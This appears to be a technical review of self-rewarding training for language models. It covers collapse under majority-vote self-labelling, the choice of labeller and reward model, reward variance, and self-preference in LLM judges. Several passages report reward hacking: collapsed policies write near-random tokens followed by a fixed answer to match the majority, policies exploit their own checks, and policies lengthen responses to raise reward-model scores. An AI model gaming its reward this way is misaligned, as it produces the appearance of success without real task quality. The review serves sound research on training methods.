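The proof depends on the *policy condition number*, $\kappa_t$, which is the coverage coefficient from the sharpening theory, recalculated after every round $t$. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the model's top-ranked response, $y_t^*(x)$. It grows quickly with response length. For example, when each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

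The first result concerns a single round of training on $n$ examples. Let $|\Pi|$ be the number of models that training could produce. Fu and colleagues prove that in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors, the failure rate is at least of the order of

$$\mathbb{P}_x\left[\pi_1(y_1^*(x)\mid x)\leq\tfrac{1}{2}\right]\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}.$$

A failure here is a prompt for which the trained model's most probable response has a probability of at most one half. Below that level, picking the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable response. The bound doubles when $\kappa_0$ quadruples, so a single round can't be relied on when the starting model spreads its probability widely and the training set is small.

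Their second result covers $T$ rounds. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final model falls short of near-certainty, meaning that its favourite response has a probability of at most $1-\delta$. With high probability, and again ignoring logarithmic factors,

$$F_T\lesssim\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}},\qquad A=\sqrt{\frac{1}{c}},\qquad B_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

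Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the model's most likely response and its second most likely, and $c$ is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round. The starting condition number $\kappa_0$ appears only in the term $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 examples per round and $c=0.01$, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

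The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that extra rounds can at most halve the bound. By their definition, $c$ covers every round, including the untrained model. Since $\kappa_0$ is an average of inverse probabilities and none of them can exceed $1/c$, $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt{c}$. The term that disappears is therefore never larger than the one that remains. A starting model with very low confidence on some prompts still weakens the guarantee through $c$, however many rounds follow.

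The guarantee also has no term for correctness. In the earlier example of sharpening, squaring the probabilities once raised the favourite response's probability from 0.36 to 0.78, and squaring them again raises it to 0.99. If that response is "Jacob Zuma", the model then names the wrong president of South Africa 99% of the time, but this still meets the theorem's criterion for success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself rather than with an outside preference.

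The theorem also doesn't cover a labeller that writes a verdict, as in the original self-rewarding loop. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a model's verdicts and its probabilities can conflict.

### How training on a model's own answers collapses

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar convergence but treat it as a cause of failure. They study policies that learn from their own majority votes. The policy solves a problem several times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and every solution with that answer gets a reward. No model acts as a judge, but the labels still come entirely from the policy. The labels also change after every training step (one batch of problems) instead of once per round.

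In their analysis, a full update with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, an answer that the policy gives 40% of the time rises to 64%, 83% and 93% after one, two and three updates. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In a related test, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and only its confidence changed.

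Such training can work well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority-vote answers to 17,398 competition problems from the DAPO dataset. Accuracy on other competitions at first rose as fast as it did with the true answers, and it roughly doubled. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the accuracy that training on the true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply.

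The reward jumped as accuracy fell. The collapsed policy was writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earned the maximum reward because identical answers always match the majority.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a policy that seems to have been partway there. The policy correctly worked out that two numbers were 109 and 33 and that their sum was 142, but in the next sentence it gave its final answer as 0.

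A collapsed policy's output depends on how the reward measures confidence. He et al. found that a policy rewarded for the total probability of its response wrote ever shorter answers, because each extra token lowers the total. Policies rewarded for average confidence across tokens filled their responses with repetition. All five rewards they tested improved the policy at first and then harmed it. With the best settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps.

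The starting model strongly affected how long training kept working. With majority voting, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was further trained on worked solutions, was still receiving mostly correct rewards at the end of the run. He and colleagues found that models that lasted longer also gained more when trained on the true answers. These results count against the idea that repeated self-training makes the starting model unimportant.

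"Collapse" can also have a milder meaning, that a model gives nearly the same answer every time it attempts a given problem. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, trained a small mathematics model on its own majority votes for 128 problems, half of which it initially tended to get wrong. By step 200, it gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on 66% to 79% of the problems where its answers had not been nearly unanimous at the start. The answers differed between problems, so the model had not settled on a single stock answer. Its accuracy on a single attempt had risen from 35% to 48%. But where the majority was wrong, the right answer could disappear from the model's attempts, and then even a better judge could not select it.

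These experiments test votes and confidence, and He and colleagues leave general self-rewarding with a written judge out of their analysis. A policy that explicitly checks its work may be more stable. The same researchers had Qwen3 models write arithmetic expressions equal to a given number and then check the results. The accuracy of the rewards dipped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its own checking, but recovered while the true success rate kept rising. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one, so this task has an unusually large generation-verification gap. On school arithmetic problems, however, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports self-play runs in which the judge's approval rose while accuracy did not.

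### Freezing the labeller or slowing it down

The simplest remedy is to stop updating the labels. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote on every problem once, then used the stored results throughout training. The policy no longer collapsed, and its accuracy was comparable to the best achieved with updated labels. They concluded that continual updating may add little and can make training unstable. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar precaution by using a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B as the judge in a baseline adapted from the self-rewarding method.

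Zhang and colleagues tried a compromise in which a slowly changing copy of the policy supplies the votes. After each step, its weights move slightly towards the policy's:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{labeller}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{labeller}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{policy}}.$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the course of training. If the policy stayed fixed, the copy would close half the gap to it in 69 steps at $\alpha = 0.99$ and in about 6,900 at $\alpha = 0.9999$. A sudden change for the worse in the policy therefore has little immediate effect on the labels.

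They compared this with a fixed copy, the policy's current votes and the true answers. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of labels | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Current policy's votes | 57.9% | 35.0% |
| Fixed copy's votes | 58.5% | 36.9% |
| Slowly updated copy's votes | 61.3% | 39.0% |
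| True answers | 65.0% | 40.7% |

For both models, the slow copy was the best of the three sources that used no true answers. All three labellers had the same lineage and size as the policy, so the comparison isolates the effect of how quickly the labeller changes much better than most studies do. The training curves end at around step 300, so they don't show that a slow copy is safe indefinitely. It would eventually absorb any bad habit that persisted in the policy.

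Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, let the current policy and a slowly updated copy vote together, with a quarter of the votes coming from the copy. They also discarded unusually confident solutions before counting the votes. When trained with ordinary majority voting, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 61.5% to a peak of 79.2% on 500 MATH problems, but finished at 47.5%. With the slow copy and the filter, it finished at 79.8%. Stopping ordinary voting at its best checkpoint would remove most of this advantage, but identifying that checkpoint requires some reliable labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that true answers to 1% of their problems were enough to choose a good stopping point.

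Collecting more votes delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. When Bai, Wu and colleagues raised the number of solutions per problem from 16 to 64, the best accuracy rose from 75.2% to 79.2%. In another version of their method, Zhang and colleagues used the majority answer to a rephrased question as the label for the original, and vice versa. Training with these labels was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

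The choice of training problems can also help prevent reward hacking. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, where the votes were more often right, and saw no reward hacking in three passes through the data. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. Smaller sets changed the policy less overall. In one run, the majority answer was wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems, yet accuracy on other competitions still improved, so an early gain doesn't show that the labels were right.

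Hwang and Hwang kept the policy's answers varied by adding a bonus for rare ones. In theory, for groups of $G$ attempts, the bonus has to be larger than $1/\log(G-1)$ times the reward for matching the majority, or 0.51 times for groups of eight. At 0.6, it almost eliminated the collapse onto one answer. The policy solved 71% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56% without the bonus, but its accuracy on a single attempt was 37%, compared with 48%. Hwang and Hwang also prove, in a simplified model of training on one problem, that a bonus that treats all answers alike can't change which answer is most common, so while it can keep the right answer among the policy's attempts, another method is needed to identify it.

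### When a fixed labeller goes stale

Keeping the labeller fixed prevents it from picking up the policy's bad habits, but also from improving as the policy does. If the labeller's majority answer to a problem is wrong, training will keep rewarding that answer even after the policy has learned enough to find the right one. This probably explains part of the gap in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the Qwen model reached 94.0% on GSM8K with a slowly updated copy as the labeller and 88.4% with a fixed copy.

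Another weakness of a fixed reward model is that it learned to score responses from an earlier stage of the policy. Suppose those responses were 50 to 150 words long, and the longer ones were usually better because the short ones left things out. A reward model trained on comparisons between them may learn to score longer responses higher. If the policy starts writing 600-word answers, the reward model will probably score them higher still, although it was never trained on comparisons at that length. Testing its accuracy on the original comparisons would not reveal this. The same problem can arise when the policy improves, because a reward model that learned to separate poor answers from decent ones may be unable to tell decent answers from excellent ones.

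Lee and colleagues tried to avoid a stale reward model by having the labeller score new responses directly. A stronger KL penalty is another defence, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. A third option is to collect labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model.

Staleness is hard to distinguish from faults that the reward model had all along. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages whose developers trained a separate judge and used it to reward the policy. When the policy was supposed to answer in English, the share of its responses in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and it often copied the Indian-language source text. The judge may have become unreliable as the responses changed, or it may always have given too little weight to the language. Only the first would be staleness. In either case,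 retraining the judge on new responses would help only if the new labels penalised the wrong language.

The source of the labeller's updates matters as much as their frequency. Ye and Benton retrained a labeller built from the policy's own model, using new examples from a stronger expert. Moonshot updated K2's critic with results from tasks with checkable answers. Both labellers kept up with the policy and received information the policy couldn't supply. In majority voting and the self-rewarding loop, only the policy's own preferences change the labeller.

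An updated labeller needs checking even when there is good reason to expect it to be better. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model learns to build software tools, and an evaluator tests how usable they are. At step 5, the researchers replaced the original evaluator with the model's current checkpoint, expecting that getting better at building tools would also make the model better at testing them. The average test score fell from 5.44 to 5.26 out of 8, and it was impossible to tell from the lower score alone whether the tools or the evaluator had become worse. The run later collapsed, mainly for other reasons. The researchers recommend measuring the evaluator's quality separately each time it changes.

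## Why a reward model from the policy's own lineage can train it better

The strongest practical argument for keeping the labeller close to the policy concerns the reward model, which scores the policy's responses during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that developers who train their own reward model usually start from the policy's fine-tuned checkpoint. A 2025 experiment suggests that the most accurate ready-made reward model can be a poor alternative, even though public benchmarks make accurate ones easy to find.

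### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model scores four responses and passes if it gives the only correct one the highest score, so guessing would give 25%. The researchers then tested whether reward models that score higher on the benchmark produce better policies.

Their policy was the fine-tuned checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, before its preference training. They trained it with each of 17 reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded the best checkpoint for each reward model. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. A version trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data averaged 60.3.

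The reward models differed in their starting checkpoint and training data. The Tülu mix contains 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix contains 80,000 selected from existing datasets. The prompts for reinforcement learning came from the Tülu mix.

| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Preference data | Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
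| Tülu 3 8B | Both mixes | 3 | 64.8–68.7 | 59.8–60.4 | 51.7–53.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu mix | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu mix, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork mix | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu mix or both | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

For the last column, the policy's starting checkpoint wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one, with no further policy training. These figures are averages over a different set of tests, so they aren't comparable with the PPO column.

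The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat model, had the highest benchmark scores but improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Those built from Tülu checkpoints and trained on correctly labelled Tülu data improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Among these, the benchmark score hardly mattered, since a reward model that scored 49.8 worked as well as one that scored 68.7.

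Some of the runs are closely matched. With the same data, learning rate and number of passes, two Tülu-based reward models trained on the Tülu mix produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3, while the Llama-based one produced a policy that scored 56.4. When the reward models were trained on both mixes, the policy scored 60.4 with the Tülu-based model and 54.5 and 55.8 with the Llama-based ones. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

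The researchers conclude that a reward model should come from the policy's lineage, but they define lineage narrowly. They treat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 as different lineages, although both were trained from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They tested no reward model from an unrelated base because they used only models with the policy's tokenizer. Mixing tokenizers is possible but complicates the training code. The experiment therefore compares only very close and slightly more distant relatives of one policy, using one algorithm.

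The cause of the Skywork result is also unclear. Malik and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts. But the Tülu mix also includes responses from the policy's starting checkpoint, and its labels come from a different source, so the prompts may not be the cause.

### Learning from the policy's own responses

One possible explanation is that a reward model judges most reliably when the responses resemble those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues gave this reason for having the starting policy write the response pairs in Constitutional AI. They expected the benefit mainly early in reinforcement learning, before the policy's responses had changed much. Their phrase "the same model for both" refers to the starting policy and the model that writes the response pairs, not to the labeller, so it does not support self-labelling.

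Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Their policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models from the policy's own checkpoint, replacing different shares of a standard dataset with pairs the policy had written. ArmoRM labelled every pair.

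A reward model trained without any of the policy's own pairs ranked 58.7% of the policy's responses correctly, compared with 66.0% for one trained only on the policy's pairs. On the standard dataset, the first was 76.2% accurate and the second 63.0%. The reward model that was worse at judging this policy would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark made of other models' responses.

This explanation doesn't fit the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2*, at least at the start of training. They were the best at choosing among 16 of the policy's own responses, so they could evidently judge its text. They may have become less reliable as the policy changed, but Malik and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, so any large early improvement should still have appeared in the results.

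### When a reward is accurate but flat

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still be a poor guide for training if it gives them nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big].$$

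Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt equally often, and two reward models score them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | True quality | Flat reward | Steep reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.52 | 1.0 |

The flat reward ranks all six pairs correctly, while the steep one reverses B and C. But the flat reward has a variance of only 0.000125, compared with 0.13 for the steep one. Under the approximation that Ye and Benton used for weak labellers, the gain from a small training step is proportional to the average product of true quality and the reward's deviation from its mean. This average is 0.0025 for the flat reward and 0.07 for the steep one, so the less accurate reward initially improves the policy 28 times as fast.

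A reward model might become flat in this way if it learned mostly from pairs in which one response was obviously bad. It could use most of its scale to separate good answers from terrible ones, and so give all of a competent policy's answers similar scores.

Multiplying the flat reward by 28 would fix the example, but it doesn't work as well in practice. Training estimates the effect of each step from a limited number of sampled responses, and multiplying the reward also multiplies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling the reward in preliminary experiments and found the same pattern as before.

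They also prove a limit on how quickly training can work. If $t_\gamma$ is the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount $\gamma$, then

$$t_\gamma=\Omega\left(\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the starting policy and $\Omega$ means "at least of the order of". Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score, however accurate the reward model is.

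A second theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first response but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes the second response but almost never the first. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response.

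In the Pythia experiment, the researchers put all the rewards on a common scale and compared the five trained reward models with ArmoRM and a compressed version of it. The compressed version kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on none of the policy's pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
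| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% |

Compressed ArmoRM improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did, even though ArmoRM was also used to measure success. One of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM for the first couple of passes through the data. This advantage was temporary because an inaccurate reward stops improving the policy sooner and can make it worse with longer training.

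Across the five trained reward models and compressed ArmoRM, the policy's true improvement after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the comparison deliberately included a perfectly accurate but flat reward, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

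All five trained reward models came from the policy's own checkpoint, so lineage can't explain the differences between them. Training on the policy's own responses was enough to double the variance. A reward model from another family might benefit from the same data, but this experiment didn't test one.

Reward variance could explain the odd result in *RewardBench 2*. Picking the best of 16 responses requires only a correct ranking, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. A reward model that ranks responses accurately but gives them similar scores would therefore do well at picking the best response and badly in reinforcement learning, as the Llama-based models did. But Malik and colleagues don't report reward variance for their 17 models, so this is a conjecture.

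Reward hacking is another possible explanation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on one 7-billion-parameter policy. The reward models' benchmark scores didn't reliably predict the results there either, and their vulnerability to hacking mattered more. The policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer responses. Training with the largest kept response length much more stable and produced the best policy.

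### Which mistakes matter to a policy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extends the argument beyond variance. It proves that a wrong score matters little if the policy rarely writes the response in question, whereas a benchmark counts that mistake in full.

Some wrong scores from a reward model can help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer (true reward 0.6) 60% of the time, an excellent one (reward 1) 5% of the time, and a useless one (reward 0) the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.41. In a simplified model of training, the push towards a response equals its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That gives 0.114 for the mediocre answer and 0.030 for the excellent one, so training at first mostly reinforces the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly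 gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.05 and only the excellent answer gets a positive push.

Shang and colleagues used this theory to design reward-model measures that take the policy into account. For policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, these measures usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, though their correlation with those results was sometimes weak. The findings support judging a reward model together with its policy, but don't show that the two must share a lineage.

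### Results against a lineage rule

Unrelated models have trained policies successfully in other experiments. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models label responses written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then used DPO to train a separate copy of that model on each set of labels. Visitors to the voting website Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

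The untrained policy had a rating of 1178. Labels from InternLM2-7B, a model from an unrelated family, raised it to 1204, while labels from a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B left it at 1176. Coming from an unrelated family wasn't enough either, since labels from the larger InternLM2-20B produced a rating of 1173. A reward model's accuracy in matching human preferences was the best predictor of success.

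The training method may explain why the results differ from those in *RewardBench 2*. Frick and colleagues used the reward models only to choose between responses for DPO. DPO doesn't use the size of the gap between scores, so a reward model whose scores are close together can still supply good labels.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a similar success with unrelated judges. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct generated several solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems and was then trained on those whose answers matched the consensus of three models from other families. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, rose by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points using its own majority answers and 5.5 using the true answers. The three judges were larger than the policy, so the gain may reflect their ability as well as their independence.

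Scores from unrelated models can work in reinforcement learning too. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to recognise whether two responses came from the same model, then fine-tuned them on human rankings. In reinforcement learning, these reward models score each response by comparing it with a reference answer. Training with these scores raised Llama 3.1 8B from 47.4% to 56.3% on 20 benchmarks and Qwen2.5-32B from 64.5% to 70.5%. The two policies have different bases, so the reward models can't have shared a lineage with both. The reference answers may explain why the scores still worked, because they gave the reward models information that ordinary ones lack.

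*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) argues that the scorer should be unrelated to the policy. It uses another model's token probabilities as the reward, and matches the text character by character when the tokenizers differ. In one comparison, the trained policy won 70% of the time against its starting checkpoint, a higher rate than that of a policy rewarded for its own confidence. The paper says this is because a scorer from the same family can only reweight responses that are already likely under the policy. That claim is too strong, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty always reweights the starting policy's responses, whatever the source of the reward, and a related model with better information could reweight them usefully.

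Together, these results show that a reward model does not always need to share the policy's lineage. The finding in *RewardBench 2* is better treated as a warning that a ready-made reward model can fail with a particular policy, even if it is accurate and fairly closely related to that policy.

### Choosing the labeller and the reward model separately

A developer can train a reward model from the policy's own lineage on labels from an unrelated model. The policy's starting checkpoint generates pairs of responses, and any suitable model labels them once. The developer then adds a scoring layer to a copy of the checkpoint, trains it on the labels, and uses it to score the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. This repeated scoring is cheaper with the copy than with the outside labeller.

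In the successful runs in *RewardBench 2*, GPT-4o supplied the labels in the Tülu mix, a Tülu checkpoint became the reward model, and the policy improved by about 6 points. This result supports using a reward model closely related to the policy, but the labels came from another company's model. DPO uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model, so the close relationship is automatic.

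If the policy's base is weak at a subject, a reward model built from it may be unable to reproduce an expert labeller's judgements. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on both mixes, the one built from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct chose the right answer to 71.6% of the benchmark's mathematics questions, and the one built from the Tülu checkpoint chose it for 57.9%. The Qwen reward model even beat one built from the larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 69.9%.

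Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who find a good reward model on a benchmark copy its training recipe rather than use the model itself. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, instead uses Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the ready-made reward model that had worked well for Oh and colleagues, and adds a length penalty.

Another option is to adapt the reward model to the policy during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that receives feedback from the policy and is repeatedly updated in small steps, and reports that this makes training more robust.

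A developer can also check for a flat reward before training by having the reward model score several of the policy's responses to each prompt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with 16 responses per prompt from Qwen3-4B, scored by Qwen3-32B. Merging the scores for different criteria into one number gave the lowest variance of the options tested, so combining them differently may help without replacing either model. The choice of prompts also matters, since favouring those with high reward variance worked better than choosing uniformly in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026).

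High variance is useful only if the scores are also accurate. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several Pythia and Llama policies, and the best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its scores rose the most during training, but it was too inaccurate for the policies to improve as much by the true measure.

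## Whether a labeller favours text from its own model

A labeller closely related to the policy may favour the policy's responses because they resemble its own writing. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own text higher than the text's quality warrants. A model that writes better than its rivals should prefer its own responses, so such a preference is not always self-preference.

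Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate bias from quality by extending the Bradley–Terry model. Let $Q(y)$ be the true quality of a response and $b(y)$ the judge's bias towards it. The probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(Q(y_1)-Q(y_2)+b(y_1)-b(y_2)\big).$$

A judge picks its own response 73% of the time if that response is better by 1 and the judge has no bias, or if the two responses are equally good and the judge has a bias of 1 towards its own. Counting how often a model picks its own response therefore can't distinguish bias from a difference in quality.

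Researchers have to hold quality fixed to isolate the bias. They can compare the judge's choices with those of people or unrelated models, or keep the response the same and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical answers, takes the average rank that outside judges give a response and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. The response's quality cancels out because all the judges read the same text. If the outside judges rank a response third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is 2.

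### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it as their own. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarise news articles. Each model then compared its summaries with those written by the other models and by people. In one test it chose the better summary, and in another it chose the one it had written. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate in the second test, which measures *self-recognition*.

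The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. Across the trained versions, models that recognised their own summaries more confidently also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. The researchers also labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary now carrying their own label. On the other dataset, and for Llama 2 on both, swapping the labels made no clear difference. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

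Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer the simpler explanation that models favour familiar text whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model can easily predict each successive token. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, most of the open models they tested chose the response with lower perplexity more often than people did. For most of these models, the tendency was about the same whether or not the model had written one of the responses. The researchers couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, the model with the most self-preference in their tests.

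Later work supports familiarity more than recognition as the explanation, at least when the judge isn't told which model wrote each response. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge responses from all four families. No model judged its own responses, so none could have recognised its own writing. A response received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges. That judge also predicted the text better, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though the researchers don't treat this as proof of cause.

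Telling a labeller who wrote a text can separately affect its rating. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences, and all ten models rated the selections. Calling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its average score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the description was true. A developer can avoid this effect by not telling the labeller who wrote each text.

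### How much of the preference is deserved

Some of the largest published figures for self-preference probably include a good deal of deserved preference. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 52 percentage points, as GPT-4's bias.

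But people preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs, and people sometimes choose wrongly. Suppose GPT-4's response is really better in 95% of pairs and people choose wrongly 10% of the time. A judge that was always right would agree with people 99% of the time when they chose GPT-4's response and 32% of the time when they chose the other one. The same measure would give this judge a bias of 0.67.

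Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this problem by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where they could check the answers. They looked at pairs in which exactly one response was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was correct 96.6% of the time. When its own solution was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Together these figures imply that its own solution was the correct one in roughly 96% of the pairs, which is why the first figure could be so high despite the second.

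The 86% isn't necessarily self-preference either, because the model had just failed to solve the problem and may have been unable to tell which solution was right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior response with an inferior response from another model. If the judge favours the replacement just as often, authorship can't be the reason. The table shows the average probability that a judge gave to each kind of inferior response.

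| Judge and task | Its own | Another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. If a judge gives its own inferior responses a probability of 40%, about 4 percentage points of that would remain. The 10.4% is an average, and the figures for individual models vary widely. Some are also uncertain, such as the figure for Qwen2.5-72B, which comes from only 20 problems. The GPT-4 result is a particular problem for the recognition theory because it comes from one of the news datasets that Panickssery and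 colleagues had used.

This correction also changes how to interpret the effect of model size. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the win rate each judge gave its own responses with the win rate a panel of three unrelated models gave them. The judge's figure was 41.7 points higher for Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 2.1 points higher for the 14-billion-parameter version. But a judge that guesses will choose its own response half the time, even if that response rarely deserves to win. Roytburg and colleagues reused the same responses and found that the smallest Qwen favoured inferior responses from other models as much as its own. Its problem was poor judgement, so it would probably have labelled just as poorly for an unrelated policy.

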